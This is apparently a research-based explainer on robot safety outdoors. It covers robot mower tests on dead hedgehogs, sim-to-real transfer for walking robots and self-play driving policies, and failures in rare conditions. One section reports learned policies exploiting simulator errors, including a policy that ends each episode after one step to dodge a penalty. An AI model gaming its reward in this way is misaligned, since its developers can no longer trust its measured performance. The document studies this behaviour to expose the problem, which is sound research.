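Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, tested how well 18 models of robot mower detect animals by driving them at dead hedgehogs. They ran the tests in 2020, using 70 hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. They tested each mower on hedgehogs from four weight classes in three positions: lying with the back to the mower, lying with the belly to the mower, and standing. That made 12 runs per mower and 216 in all. They started most of the mowers three metres away, on a flat lawn in daylight, and aimed them straight at the animal.

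No mower detected a hedgehog without touching it, not even those with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. Many nudged the animal and turned away. Others drove over it, causing injuries that ranged from small punctures to disembowelment and one partial decapitation. None detected the juveniles weighing under 200 grams, although some passed over them without leaving a visible injury because the juveniles were shorter than the cutting height. The researchers had raised the blades to their highest setting to spare the grass, so a mower on a lower setting might do more damage.

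Some models did no damage in any run, which is encouraging but limited evidence. With no injuries in twelve runs, the true injury rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

The 2021 paper linked pivoting blades, skid plates and front-wheel drive to fewer injuries, but a second round of tests did not confirm this. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs (Erinaceus europaeus)*, drove 19 models at hedgehogs in six positions and found that none of the technical features they analysed affected the chance of injury. Smaller animals were more likely to be hurt, and height mattered most. A mower detected a hedgehog without touching it only once.

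The difference may come from the statistics. The first analysis treated every run as independent, so a mower that was dangerous for some unrelated reason could count against its type of blade twelve times. The second did better by allowing each mower model its own injury rate, but it tested the technical features only on runs where the researchers had measured the hedgehog's height. All of those runs were from the 2023 round, in which just two of the 19 mowers had fixed blades, so the analysis could easily have missed a real benefit from pivoting blades.

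A dead hedgehog is also an imperfect substitute for a live one. When researchers put live hedgehogs in front of a disarmed mower, the animals most often stood with their snouts tucked in (43% of cases). A carcass won't hold that position, so the team used the closest one it could, which leaves a small reality gap between the test and the garden.

The experiments estimate how likely a mower is to fail when it meets a hedgehog and how much harm it does, but not how often they meet. No count of encounters per hour of mowing seems to exist, and according to the 2021 paper, nobody had rigorously quantified how many injured hedgehogs in rescue centres were hurt by mowers. The encounter rate must depend heavily on the time of day, because hedgehogs are nocturnal and some owners run their mowers after sunset. For example, a mower that met a hedgehog on ten nights a year and injured one in five would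 injure two a year on average. Running it only in daylight could nearly eliminate the encounters without any change to its sensors.

### Simplifying the site or handling more situations

An operator can limit long-tail events by simplifying the site, as mines do when they close haul roads and as Waymo did when it took its taxis off freeways. Otherwise the machine has to handle more situations. Simplifying often costs little, and it works best where one organisation controls the site.

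A simplified site has to stay simple, however, and a check can quickly go out of date, as the Tolleson crane shows. Suppose a crane goes up at a random moment between scans five hours apart. It will stand unnoticed for two and a half hours on average, and if six drones an hour use the route, 15 will fly towards it in that time. Hourly scans would reduce this to three. A detector on the drone that catches nine cranes in ten would reduce the 15 dangerous approaches to 1.5, and both measures together would reduce them to 0.3.

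The last figure assumes that the scans and the detector fail independently. That is reasonable for a crane that went up after the scan, but less so for a cable, because a cable thin enough for a surveyor to overlook is also hard for a camera to detect.

Machines can also handle unfamiliar things without recognising them. A mower with a good collision sensor turns away from a hedgehog, a shoe or a garden gnome. It can rely on touch because it moves slowly, and blades that fold back on impact may limit the damage when the sensor fails. An 80-pound drone flying at more than 60 mph can't rely on touch and must detect an obstacle early enough to avoid it.

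Drone companies can't close off their customers' gardens. Michael Healander, whose company, Airspace Link, helps coordinate drone traffic, told WXYZ after the Huntington Woods crash that some locations aren't mapped well enough, and that the solution was probably more detection on the aircraft. Poles and wires differ from town to town, and Amazon said in August 2026 that it planned to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year.

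## How is a simulation-trained policy made to work outdoors?

A drone that must avoid poles and wires in every town, or a robot that must walk through mud, needs far more practice than its developers could safely arrange outdoors. A simulator can provide the practice, but the policy must then control a real machine whose motors are slower, sensors noisier and surroundings messier than the simulated ones. Aljalbout and colleagues divide the remedies for this reality gap into two groups. Developers can reduce the gap, either by making the simulator more accurate or by choosing sensors, commands and hardware that are easy to simulate. They can also train a policy that works despite the gap.

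In one approach to transfer, developers build a simulator that includes everything relevant to the task, reduce its differences from reality as far as they can, and choose a training method that tolerates the differences that remain. They then train the policy, test it on the real machine, adjust the simulator to match the results, and train again.

### Measuring the machine

System identification means measuring a real machine in order to set the simulator's parameters, such as the mass of each limb and the strength of each motor. Engineers send the machine a series of commands and record its motion. They then feed the same commands to the simulator and adjust its parameters until the simulated motion matches the recording. One measure of the mismatch is the offline replay error:

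replay error = (1/T) × sum over T time steps of (simulated state − recorded state)²

Engineers measure delays as well as forces. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that could stop in 40 metres if its brakes responded instantly needs 44 metres if they take a fifth of a second to respond. A policy trained without this delay will brake 4 metres too late.

Different parameter values can fit the same recording. If a robot pushes a block with a force of 10 newtons and the block accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the block could weigh 2 kg and have a friction coefficient of 0.3, or weigh 2.5 kg and have a coefficient of 0.2 (taking gravity as 10 metres per second squared). A push of 20 newtons distinguishes the two, because the lighter block would accelerate at 7 metres per second squared and the heavier one at 6. Some researchers therefore train robots to make the movements that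 reveal most about the unknown parameters. Others estimate a probability for each combination of values instead of choosing one.

### Correcting the simulator with recorded motion

Measurement can't repair a simulator that leaves an effect out. If the simulated legs are perfectly rigid, no value for their mass will make them bend. Engineers can instead train a residual model, a neural network that learns the difference between simulated and recorded motion:

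next state = simulator's prediction + learned correction

Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of fast quadrotor flight, for which Bauersfeld and colleagues started with a standard model of the forces on rotor blades and trained a network to add the forces and torques that model leaves out. Other researchers correct the commands sent to the simulator rather than the motion it produces.

*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network to model the joints of ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 44 kg. Each joint contains a spring as well as a motor, which makes its response hard to calculate. The network estimates this response from the joint's position error and speed at the current moment and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. The researchers trained a separate network for each robot.

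Learned corrections are most reliable for the kinds of motion that the engineers recorded. A correction learned from gentle flights could make a simulator less accurate in a strong gust, where the network has to extrapolate beyond its training data.

### Choosing sensor inputs and commands

Developers can also avoid what they can't simulate well. Colour images are hard to render realistically, so many robots use distance measurements instead. Lee and colleagues' policy used only joint sensors and an inertial measurement unit, which measures rotation and acceleration. Snow, water and thick plants interfere with cameras and lidar, but a robot standing in them can still sense the position of its own legs.

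The choice of commands matters too. Lee and colleagues' policy outputs 16 numbers that adjust the rhythm of the four legs and the target positions of the feet, rather than setting motor torques directly. A conventional controller converts these numbers into joint movements. The built-in rhythm lifts and lowers the feet in a trot, so the policy only has to learn how to modify it, but this also limits the robot to trotting.

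Aljalbout and colleagues also recommend running the same control software at the same rate in simulation and on the machine, because even a missing filter or safety check can change how the machine responds. Many developers penalise large or abrupt commands during training. Operating the machine slowly at first also helps, since delays and modelling errors have less effect at low speed.

### Domain randomisation

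However carefully engineers measure a machine, they can't measure every field it will cross. Domain randomisation trains the policy in many slightly different simulated worlds so that it tolerates the differences it meets in reality. For each practice run, the simulator draws new values for properties such as friction, mass, sensor noise, delay and lighting. Training then searches for the policy with the best average score:

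best policy = the π that maximises the average of J(π, ξ), with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

Here ξ is one set of simulator parameters, p(ξ) is the distribution the developers chose for them, and J(π, ξ) is the expected total reward of policy π under those parameters. If the distribution includes conditions close to the real ones, the developers don't need to know the real ones exactly.

Training on too wide a range of conditions makes the policy overcautious. Suppose a car can see 20 metres ahead and must always be able to stop within that distance. It can drive at about 18 metres per second on a dry road, where the friction coefficient is typically 0.8, but only 9 on packed snow, where it is typically 0.2. If the policy trains on both surfaces, can't tell them apart and is penalised heavily for each crash, it will learn to drive at 9 metres per second everywhere. If the car never operates in snow,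 the wider range halves its speed for no benefit.

If the range of simulated conditions is too narrow, it leaves out conditions that the machine will meet. Even within the range, conditions that the simulator rarely samples have little effect on the average score, so a policy can score well overall and still fail in them.

To set the range, some developers start with a narrow one and widen it as the policy succeeds, while others estimate it from recordings of the real machine. Developers can also use the probabilities from system identification directly as p(ξ). In adversarial training, a second policy learns to apply the disturbances that the first handles worst.

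Lee and colleagues adjusted terrain difficulty throughout training. Their simulator generated hills, steps and stairs, and favoured terrain on which the robot made adequate progress between 50% and 90% of the time. When they instead drew terrain evenly from the whole range, much of it made the robot fail early, and the robot learned little from those attempts. It also had a significantly lower success rate in later tests.

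### Teacher and student policies

A simulator contains exact information that a robot can't measure outdoors, such as the shape of the ground around each foot and how slippery it is. In teacher-student training, a teacher policy uses this information to learn the task, and a student policy then learns to imitate the teacher from only the sensor data that the real machine would have.

Lee and colleagues' teacher received the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction, the contact forces and any outside push. It learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating those that earn more reward. The student received up to two seconds of readings from the robot's body sensors. The training software adjusted the student to minimise

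loss = (teacher's action − student's action)² + (teacher's summary − student's summary)²

The teacher's network compresses its information about the terrain into a short list of numbers, which is the summary. The second term therefore trains the student to infer the terrain from how the robot has been moving. For example, if a foot stops early in its swing, there is probably a step in front of it.

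During this stage the student controlled the simulated robot, while the teacher supplied the correct action for every state the student reached. This method is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. If the student trained only on the teacher's own walking, its data would rarely include a robot about to fall, and it would not learn to recover.

Both the teacher and the memory improved the student's performance. A student trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher couldn't walk on a slope or climb a step. When a 50-newton sideways force pushed the simulated robot for five seconds, a student with two seconds of memory strayed 35.5% less from its course than one with 0.02 seconds.

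The student also learned a reflex that nobody had programmed. ANYmal normally lifts its front feet about 13 cm, so a foot hits the face of a 16.8 cm step. After the collision, the policy raised the foot by up to 22.5 cm on the next swing and cleared the step. It did the same when the robot's shin hit the obstacle, a collision that a conventional controller relying on contact sensors in the feet could miss.

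Imitation works badly when the right action depends on something the student can't infer. If a hole is hidden in long grass, the teacher knows where it is and steps left or right around it, but the student can't tell which side is safe. Averaging the two actions minimizes squared error but takes the student straight into the hole. This may be one reason some researchers, including Radosavovic and colleagues in their work on humanoid robots, combine imitation with reinforcement learning. The student then loses reward for falling in, and can learn to slow down in long grass.

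### Adapting to recent motion

A machine that can estimate its current conditions can adjust to them instead of using one cautious behaviour everywhere. Rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar and colleagues introduced for walking robots in 2021, trains a policy to use such an estimate. During training in simulation, one network compresses the true conditions, such as friction and load, into a short list of numbers, and the policy learns to act on that list. A second network learns to estimate the same numbers from the robot's recent movements and commands. On the real robot, where the true conditions are unknown, the policy uses the second network's estimates, which are updated as the robot moves.

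Lee and colleagues' student policy similarly infers the terrain, but it also learns to copy the teacher's actions. In both cases, the policy's parameters stay fixed outdoors, and only its estimate of the conditions changes.

In the example of the dry and snowy roads, a car that could estimate friction would drive at 18 metres per second on the dry road and 9 on the snowy one. But it would estimate friction from its recent motion, so it could only do so for a surface it had already touched. If a dry road turned to snow round a bend, the car would still choose 18 metres per second until it reached the snow.

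### Training on simulated and real data together

Developers can also mix real recordings into the training. In the simplest form, called co-training, the network learns from both sources at once:

total loss = (1 − w) × loss on simulated data + w × loss on real data

The weight w matters because simulated data is usually much more plentiful than real data. With a million simulated hours and a thousand real ones, only 0.1% of randomly drawn examples would be real. A developer might set w to 20% so that the real recordings have a noticeable effect, but a high weight on a small dataset risks teaching the network that dataset's peculiarities.

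Niu and colleagues use a more selective method, in which the policy learns less from simulated situations where the simulated motion differs greatly from real motion. Aljalbout and colleagues report benefits from mixed training mainly for robot arms that use cameras. Outdoor machines would plausibly benefit too, but a few hours of recordings cover much less of the variety in outdoor conditions than of the variety on a kitchen table.

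### Training, testing and adjusting

Reinforcement learning requires so much trial and error that developers rely on parallel simulation. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a second network, called the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. The training software compares the actual reward with this prediction, adjusts the policy to favor actions that did better than predicted, and repeats the process.

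Developers then test the policy on the real machine. To find out whether simulation scores predict real ones, they can run several policies in both settings and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A high correlation means that improvements in simulation generally carry over to reality, but the scores may still differ. If a simulator overstates every policy's success rate by ten percentage points, the correlation is perfect, so developers can use the simulator to choose the best policy but not to find out how often that policy will fail.

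The simulator also doesn't have to be equally accurate everywhere. Aljalbout and colleagues cite experiments in which a model that was accurate mainly around successful behaviour led to better control than a uniformly accurate one. This makes sense for everyday performance, but a machine in trouble may quickly leave the region where such a model is accurate.

### Walking robots on natural ground

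Lee and colleagues ran their trained policy on two generations of ANYmal robots without further tuning. The robots walked through mud, snow, rubble, running water and thick vegetation, although the simulator had contained only rigid ground without vegetation. In a forest, the researchers compared the policy with a leading conventional controller. The learned policy never fell in these trials and averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.34 in mud, while the conventional controller averaged about 0.20 on both. These averages overstate the conventional controller's performance, because it often fell and the researchers counted only the time it spent walking.

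This is strong evidence that a policy can transfer without a realistic simulation of everything it will meet. The policy probably transferred because mud and branches affect the robot through slips, pushes and blocked feet, which it had practised handling. The robot could also climb steps of up to 13.4 cm with a 10 kg load, 22.7% of its own weight, although the simulator had never included that load.

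The policy also controlled two robots in an underground competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It completed four 60-minute missions without a failure. If that amounts to four hours of walking, then by the rule of three the true failure rate could be as high as one every 80 minutes. Human operators could also steer the robots remotely, so the robots did not choose their routes entirely on their own. The policy could not see ahead, so it would have walked off a cliff if an operator had steered it towards one.

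In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) added sensors that measure the terrain ahead. These sensors can be badly wrong, for example when tall grass looks like solid ground. Their policy therefore combines the terrain measurements with body sensing. *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (2023) explains that the policy learns when to rely on the terrain measurements and when to fall back on the body sensors. The robot completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people.

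*Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022), a review of this work, adds that the robot didn't fall on the hike, which included wet rock, tree roots and slopes of more than 38%. The new policy was faster than the blind one even on flat ground. The blind policy had trained on rough terrain it couldn't see, so it always had to allow for rough ground, while the new one could detect flat ground. The review criticizes the researchers for comparing the two policies only indoors, which means the hike doesn't show how much the extra sensors helped outdoors.

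### Flying, off-road and farm machines

By 2026 the same methods had spread well beyond four-legged robots. Aljalbout and colleagues' survey includes humanoid robots that learned to walk in simulation, racing drones that beat human champions, and an off-road driving system trained without real data. More recently, Krinner and colleagues used exact information from the simulator to speed up the training of a drone that races using its camera.

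Some of these successes are better evidence than others of how a machine will perform in uncontrolled places. A racing drone flies at the limit of its motors, which severely tests the simulated physics, but its course and gates are known. A delivery drone flies more gently but has to detect a fibre-optic cable that isn't on any map. The survey also doesn't give failure rates over long periods outdoors, so it is better evidence of what simulation-trained machines can do than of how reliably they do it.

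The survey's examples include no farm machines. Tractors often work with soil that gives way under their wheels and plants that bend, and the survey still lists deformation and contact among the hardest things to simulate. ANYmal's walk through mud suggests that a policy might steer a tractor across soft ground without an exact model of that ground. Ploughing is probably harder to transfer, because the machine has to change the soil in a particular way rather than just cross it.

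### Simulated self-play for driving

Driving depends less on contact with the ground and more on other people. In self-play, copies of one policy control all the road users in a simulation, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple used this method to train a driving policy without recordings of human drivers (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025).

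The Gigaflow simulator ran 38,400 worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. It started from eight synthetic maps with 136 km of road in total, which it stretched, sheared and mirrored for variety. Each road user tried to reach a random destination and lost reward for collisions, running red lights and harsh movements. The simulator randomised these penalties, so some drivers were cautious, some ran lights, and a few drove against traffic. A driver couldn't observe the others' penalties, so the policy had to learn to cope with every kind of driver.

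A full training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days. At less than $5 per million km, it cost under $8,000.

As the policy improved, most of its experience became ordinary driving, which the critic predicted almost exactly, so there was little to learn from it. The researchers discarded up to 80% of the examples and kept those in which an action turned out clearly better or worse than the critic predicted. This supports the earlier suggestion that ordinary driving adds less noise late in training than Liu and Feng's theorem assumes. It also shows how a simulator can partly overcome the curse of rarity by generating new situations until enough of them are informative.

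The policy beat specialised systems on three established simulation benchmarks, two of which use recorded situations from real roads. In one of those two, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged that the policy could have avoided only five. In most of the others, vehicles or pedestrians already overlapped when the scenario began, or simulated drivers swerved into the policy's car.

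With Gigaflow's own traffic, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. For reference, the paper cites a police-reported crash about every 829,000 km for American drivers. But for this test the researchers reduced the random disturbances and made every road user a copy of the same policy, set to drive safely. The Waymax scenarios each cover less than 100 metres, or under 4,410 km in total, so five avoidable collisions amount to at least one every 880 km. Those scenarios contain more difficult interactions and faulty data than ordinary driving, so this isn't a road crash rate either. The difference between the two figures shows how much the result depends on the traffic.

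Other researchers have found the same dependence. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested planners trained by self-play with fixed rewards. These planners rarely caused collisions among copies of themselves, but did worse among cars following the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how a driver follows the car ahead. The paper describes Gigaflow's randomised penalties as an effective remedy, though one that takes substantial resources to train and tune. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach in other software, with the long-term aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting policies did not match Gigaflow's performance.

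Gigaflow's road users may also be too alike. According to *SHRED* (2026), they all use one motion model designed for vehicles, so a simulated pedestrian presumably can't step sideways. *SHRED* instead gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians their own motion models and goals.

Self-play can also produce competent driving that people find hard to predict. *SPACeR* (2025) therefore rewards a policy for behaving like a separate model of human drivers. Even a little human data may help, according to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). A policy trained on 100 maps caused a collision in 28.9% of tests with cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced this to 16.8%, but adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Training on 10,000 maps without human data reduced it much further, to 3.2%.

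Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that they worked entirely in simulation and have yet to show that their policy transfers to a real car. Their policy also receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, so it does not have to detect a cyclist in a camera image. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) moves closer to a complete system by training on simulated camera images. It uses DAgger because reinforcement learning would need too much data for such a large network. *SHRED* describes another approach, TerraTransfer, which connects a self-play policy to a vision network already trained on other images.

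### Adapting to a new city without human demonstrations

A policy learned from human drivers in one city can fail in another with different roads and rules. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) adapted a policy that imitated drivers in Boston to work in Singapore, where people drive on the left. Their method, NOMAD, uses only the new city's map and basic facts such as speed limits and traffic density.

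NOMAD places simulated cars on 3,200 sections of the Singapore map, with eight different sets of starting points and destinations for each. The cars then practise by self-play. Each earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty discourages the policy from abandoning actions that the Boston policy considered likely:

objective = expected reward − 0.08 × difference from the Boston policy

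The difference is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It preserves human driving habits from Boston except where Singapore's roads require different ones.

The original policy reached its destination in 42% of nine-second tests on the Singapore map, and the adapted versions did so in 87% to 94%. A policy trained to imitate Singapore drivers in 3,200 recorded scenarios succeeded in 55%. A policy trained from scratch through self-play succeeded nearly every time but drove less like a person. Extra self-play on the Boston map helped much less, so the adapted policy evidently benefited from practising on Singapore's roads.

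The policy improved mostly by staying on the road. Failures that involved leaving it fell from 36% of tests to 0.9%, and those that involved a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Each test lasted nine seconds, so 0.7% is still about one collision every 21 minutes of driving. These results come only from simulation, where copies of the policy controlled all the moving vehicles. Wang and colleagues say the results are not evidence that the policy is ready for real roads, and note that a map doesn't capture local driving customs.

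### What commercial driving systems learn from

Commercial driving systems still appear to learn mainly from recorded driving. Wang and colleagues write that developers usually enter a new city by collecting human driving there and retraining the policy on it, and cite Waymo's 2025 plan to gather data in Tokyo with people driving its cars. They also report that the British developer Wayve can use its large driving model in some new cities without new recordings, but needs recordings where traffic behaves very differently.

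Perception has the strongest reason to depend on recordings, because a detector must learn what real cameras and lidar produce, and simulators reproduce this imperfectly. Prediction and planning can also start from recordings, which show how people behave. Simulation is most useful in planning, because recordings cover badly what happens after the car does something the human driver didn't do.

None of these papers breaks down a company's training by component, so the exact role of simulation in training any particular taxi is uncertain. The experiments show that planning can be learned almost entirely in simulation, at least well enough to succeed in other simulations, but not that any commercial taxi learned to drive that way.

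## Why can a policy that transfers well still fail in rare conditions?

Developers usually judge transfer by an average, such as the success rate over a set of trials. A policy can have an excellent average and still fail nearly every time a rare condition occurs, because those failures are too few to affect the average much.

The usual measure of a simulator's accuracy has the same weakness. Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics gap as

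dynamics gap = average, over real states and actions, of D(simulator's prediction of the next state, real next state)

Here D measures how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose D runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with nothing in common. A simulator with an error of 0.01 in every state has a gap of 0.01. A second simulator has the same error in 99.999% of states and is completely wrong in the rest:

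0.99999 × 0.01 + 0.00001 × 1 ≈ 0.01001

The two gaps differ by 0.1%, which is probably too little to measure. But a machine that chooses an action ten times a second encounters a one-in-100,000 moment about every 2.8 hours. If an engineer compared the second simulator with 10,000 randomly chosen moments from the machine's logs, there would be only a 10% chance of including even one moment where the simulator is useless.

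Simulators also tend to be less accurate in rare states, because engineers tune them on recordings of mostly ordinary operation. A mine truck's logs may contain thousands of hours of driving on dry roads but only a few minutes of sliding in mud.

### Policies that exploit the simulator's mistakes

During training, a policy also reaches states where engineers haven't checked the simulator. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the most reward, including actions that work only because the simulator is wrong.

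In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a world model, a neural network that predicts what a robot will sense next, for an ANYmal-family robot. Singh trained versions of the network on 200 seconds of walking in which the robot never fell, trained policies inside them, and ran those policies in a conventional physics simulator. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of episodes inside the learned simulators, but in all 80 episodes in the physics simulator.

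The failed policies had moved 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as a policy that walked properly. The networks had no examples of falling to learn from. Even when Singh gave them the true history leading up to a fall, they predicted it in at most 12% of cases.

Better accuracy on ordinary walking didn't prevent failures. Singh took a published version of the model that did produce walking policies and trained 18 copies of it a little further on data from the physics simulator. All 18 predicted normal walking more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them, including the three most accurate, produced mostly failing policies.

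Some developers penalise a policy for entering states where several networks make different predictions, since this suggests that none of the predictions is reliable. In one of Singh's simulators, the penalty was larger than any reward the policy could get by walking, so the policy learned to end each episode after a single step.

This is a single-author preprint about one gait on flat ground, and it uses a physics simulator in place of the real robot. A simulator based on equations can't leave out falls in the same way, because it applies gravity whether or not anyone has recorded a fall. But it has other errors that a policy can exploit. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simplified contact models can produce forces with no physical counterpart, and a walking policy could learn to use those forces to push off.

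### People who behave too regularly

A policy can also exploit the way simulated people behave. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators typically give them predefined movements and a few basic reactions to the robot. If every simulated pedestrian steps back when a delivery robot approaches, the robot may learn that driving at people clears the pavement, but a real pedestrian looking at a phone won't step back.

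Liu and Feng point out that rare behaviour is especially hard to model because a tiny absolute error can be fatal. Suppose real drivers run a certain red light one time in a million. A model in which they never run it is off by only one in a million, but training on it gives a policy no incentive to check the crossing road. A model in which they run it 100 times in a million is off by only 99 in a million, but it could teach the policy to hesitate at green lights.

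### Conditions that occur together

Domain randomisation often samples each property of the simulated world separately. If rain, glare, tyre wear and road layout vary independently, all four will fall in the worst tenth of their ranges in only one simulated run out of 10,000, which is too rare to affect training much. In reality, a single storm can soak the road and close part of it, forcing a car with worn tyres to take a detour facing low sun and glare from the wet tarmac.

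Sensor errors also occur together. Many simulators add independent random noise to each reading and often leave out multipath, in which a satellite signal bounces off a building or a quarry wall before reaching the receiver. Suppose each position reading is wrong by about 2 metres. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 readings reduces the error to about 0.2 metres, and the policy can learn to rely on that accuracy. If multipath shifts all 100 readings by the same 2 metres, the average is still wrong by 2 metres, which is more than half the width of a traffic lane.

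A simulation that varies one property by itself can even get the direction of its effect wrong. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) ran five lidar-based car detectors on winter recordings from Michigan and Canada. Detection improved in heavier snowfall because the cars there returned more laser points. They had expected it to get worse, as simulations usually predict.

The falling snow did lower some scores. When Yang and Bos filtered the flakes out of the Michigan recordings, scores rose by an average of 6.7%, although filtering made almost no difference to the Canadian ones. Something else that came with the snowfall evidently raised scores by more than the flakes lowered them. Yang and Bos suspect that snow lying on the cars made them larger and less mirror-like, but they have not tested this. Simulations mostly model snow in the air, not on surfaces, so they would miss such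 an effect.

### Effects the simulator leaves out

Randomisation can't vary a property that the simulator doesn't model, such as how the battery's voltage changes with temperature and age. Suppose a walking robot uses 40% of its maximum torque on flat ground and 90% to climb a kerb. On a cold morning, a weak battery reduces the available torque by 15%. The robot still walks normally on flat ground, so a test there would show no performance gap, but it can no longer climb the kerb.

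Safety mechanisms can cause similar surprises. Many real robots slow to a stop when they lose their radio link, a behaviour that simulators almost never include. Training without it never exposes a policy to this kind of slowdown, which could happen halfway across a road.

Adversarial training helps with bad combinations of simulated properties. It can't find a weak battery in a simulator whose batteries are always full.

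### Fog, snow and dust in the sensors

Bad weather is hard to simulate accurately, even when developers know they need to. For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded driving in real fog and snow in and around Beijing, and also used published simulation methods to add fog and snow to clear-weather recordings. They tested a camera-based car detector trained only in clear weather on both the real and the simulated bad weather. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the cars and raises fewer false alarms.

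| Weather | Score on real recordings | Score with simulated weather, three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 to 31.4 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 to 22.4 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 22.7 to 30.6 |

The simulated scores are close to the real ones for light snow, but about twice as high for moderate snow and three to four times as high for fog. (A fourth method gave the same score in every condition, so it apparently left the images unchanged.) The real and simulated recordings also show different roads and traffic, so the weather may not explain the whole difference.

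By contrast, the simulations underestimated a lidar-based detector, which scored 58.2 in real moderate snow but 18.6 to 33.2 in simulated snow. A developer who relied on these simulations could release a camera system for use in fog it can't handle and unnecessarily restrict the use of a lidar system in snow.

Fog reduces what lidar can detect. Each laser pulse reflects off the droplets as well as any car behind them, and conventional software keeps only the clear peaks in the returning light. *Fog-FWL* (2026) reports that in dense fog this filtering discards most of the returns from objects. A simulator that only traces each laser beam to the first solid surface doesn't reproduce this loss. The dataset's real recordings were made in artificial fog, so natural fog may behave somewhat differently.

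Radar is one remedy for lidar's weakness in bad weather. *RADE-Net* (2026) found that fog, rain, sleet and snow drastically reduced lidar's performance but affected radar less. However, its radar detector detected pedestrians and cyclists poorly, partly because they reflect little of the signal.

Developers may also fail to foresee an effect, as with the desert dust that disturbed the altitude readings of Amazon's drones.

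### Grass that looks solid

Tall grass reflects laser pulses much as a wall does, but a heavy vehicle can drive through the grass. In *PIVOT*, Jiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drove a wheeled robot five times around a 1,277-metre route, using a planner that judged the ground only by the shape that lidar measured. The robot drove itself for 100% of the distance across a parking lot, but only 12.3% in grass and 22.7% in woods. An operator took over 11 times, and in eight of those cases the planner had rejected ground that the robot could cross.

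*Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (Jia, Li and How, 2025) reports the same weakness in a different system. The shape-based planner used for comparison failed every field trial with tall but passable vegetation, although each set had only three trials.

In simulated tests in *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026), the software treated high grass as an obstacle and could not follow a reference path that ran through it. The planners followed hand-written rules, so these results don't measure a loss in transfer from simulation. But a policy trained in a simulator that represents plants as solid objects would learn the same mistake.

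Most such errors only make the machine stop unnecessarily, but failing to stop when it should is more dangerous. If a simulator's grass never hides anything, a tractor may learn that grass is always safe to drive through, when grass in a real field may hide a rock or a fawn.

### Soft ground and standing water

*GM-Loco* (2026) explains that sand, gravel and loose soil can behave like a solid or a fluid depending on the load. A foot that presses gently may stay on the surface, while one that strikes hard sinks. Most training simulators use rigid ground. *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface* (2026) compared simulations of rigid ground and loose soil. On the soil, the robot's gait changed and its joints needed higher average and peak torque. A policy trained on rigid ground might therefore need more torque on loose soil than the motors can deliver.

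Few field studies have measured this loss, though Lee and colleagues' robot was about a quarter slower in mud than on moss. Better soil models may help on looser ground. The humanoid robot in *GM-Loco* trained with one and then walked on real gravel-like basalt and beach sand.

Standing water is a different problem because its depth can be impossible to see. The taxi in San Antonio detected the water and drove on. A simulator can easily include puddles of every depth, but puddles of different depths can look the same to a camera, so the policy has to rely on how often puddles are deep.

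Suppose one simulated puddle in 1,000 is deep enough to sweep the car away, and losing the car is 500 times as bad as taking a detour. Driving through is then half as bad as a detour on average, so training will produce a policy that drives through. On a night when one puddle in ten is deep, driving through is on average 50 times as bad as a detour.

The policy could learn to be more careful after heavy rain only if the simulator makes deep water more common then. If the simulator samples rainfall and water depth independently, the policy can't learn to predict depth from rainfall.

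### Does more varied training produce general competence?

Developers can reply that a policy doesn't need to practise every rare condition, because sufficiently varied training may teach it general skills that also work in conditions nobody simulated. It can also practise in simulation the disturbances that matter most for robustness, which *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) notes are rare on real hardware.

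Research on walking robots provides good evidence for this reply, including Lee and colleagues' tests in mud and snow. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a policy in simulation for a small four-legged robot. On the real robot, the policy followed speed commands about as well as the manufacturer's controller and recovered better from large disturbances. A robot that can recover from a slip can do so whether the cause is ice, mud or wet leaves.

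Jiao and colleagues provide some evidence for general competence in perception, though not from simulation. When their planner found no path, they used GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model, to estimate from lidar images how hard the ground would be to cross. The robot then drove itself through all of the grass and 92.6% of the woods. It still stopped, correctly, for a closed gate, a fallen branch and a human dummy. The route took 65 minutes instead of 45. The tests covered only one route, so they don't show how the model would perform on less familiar ground.

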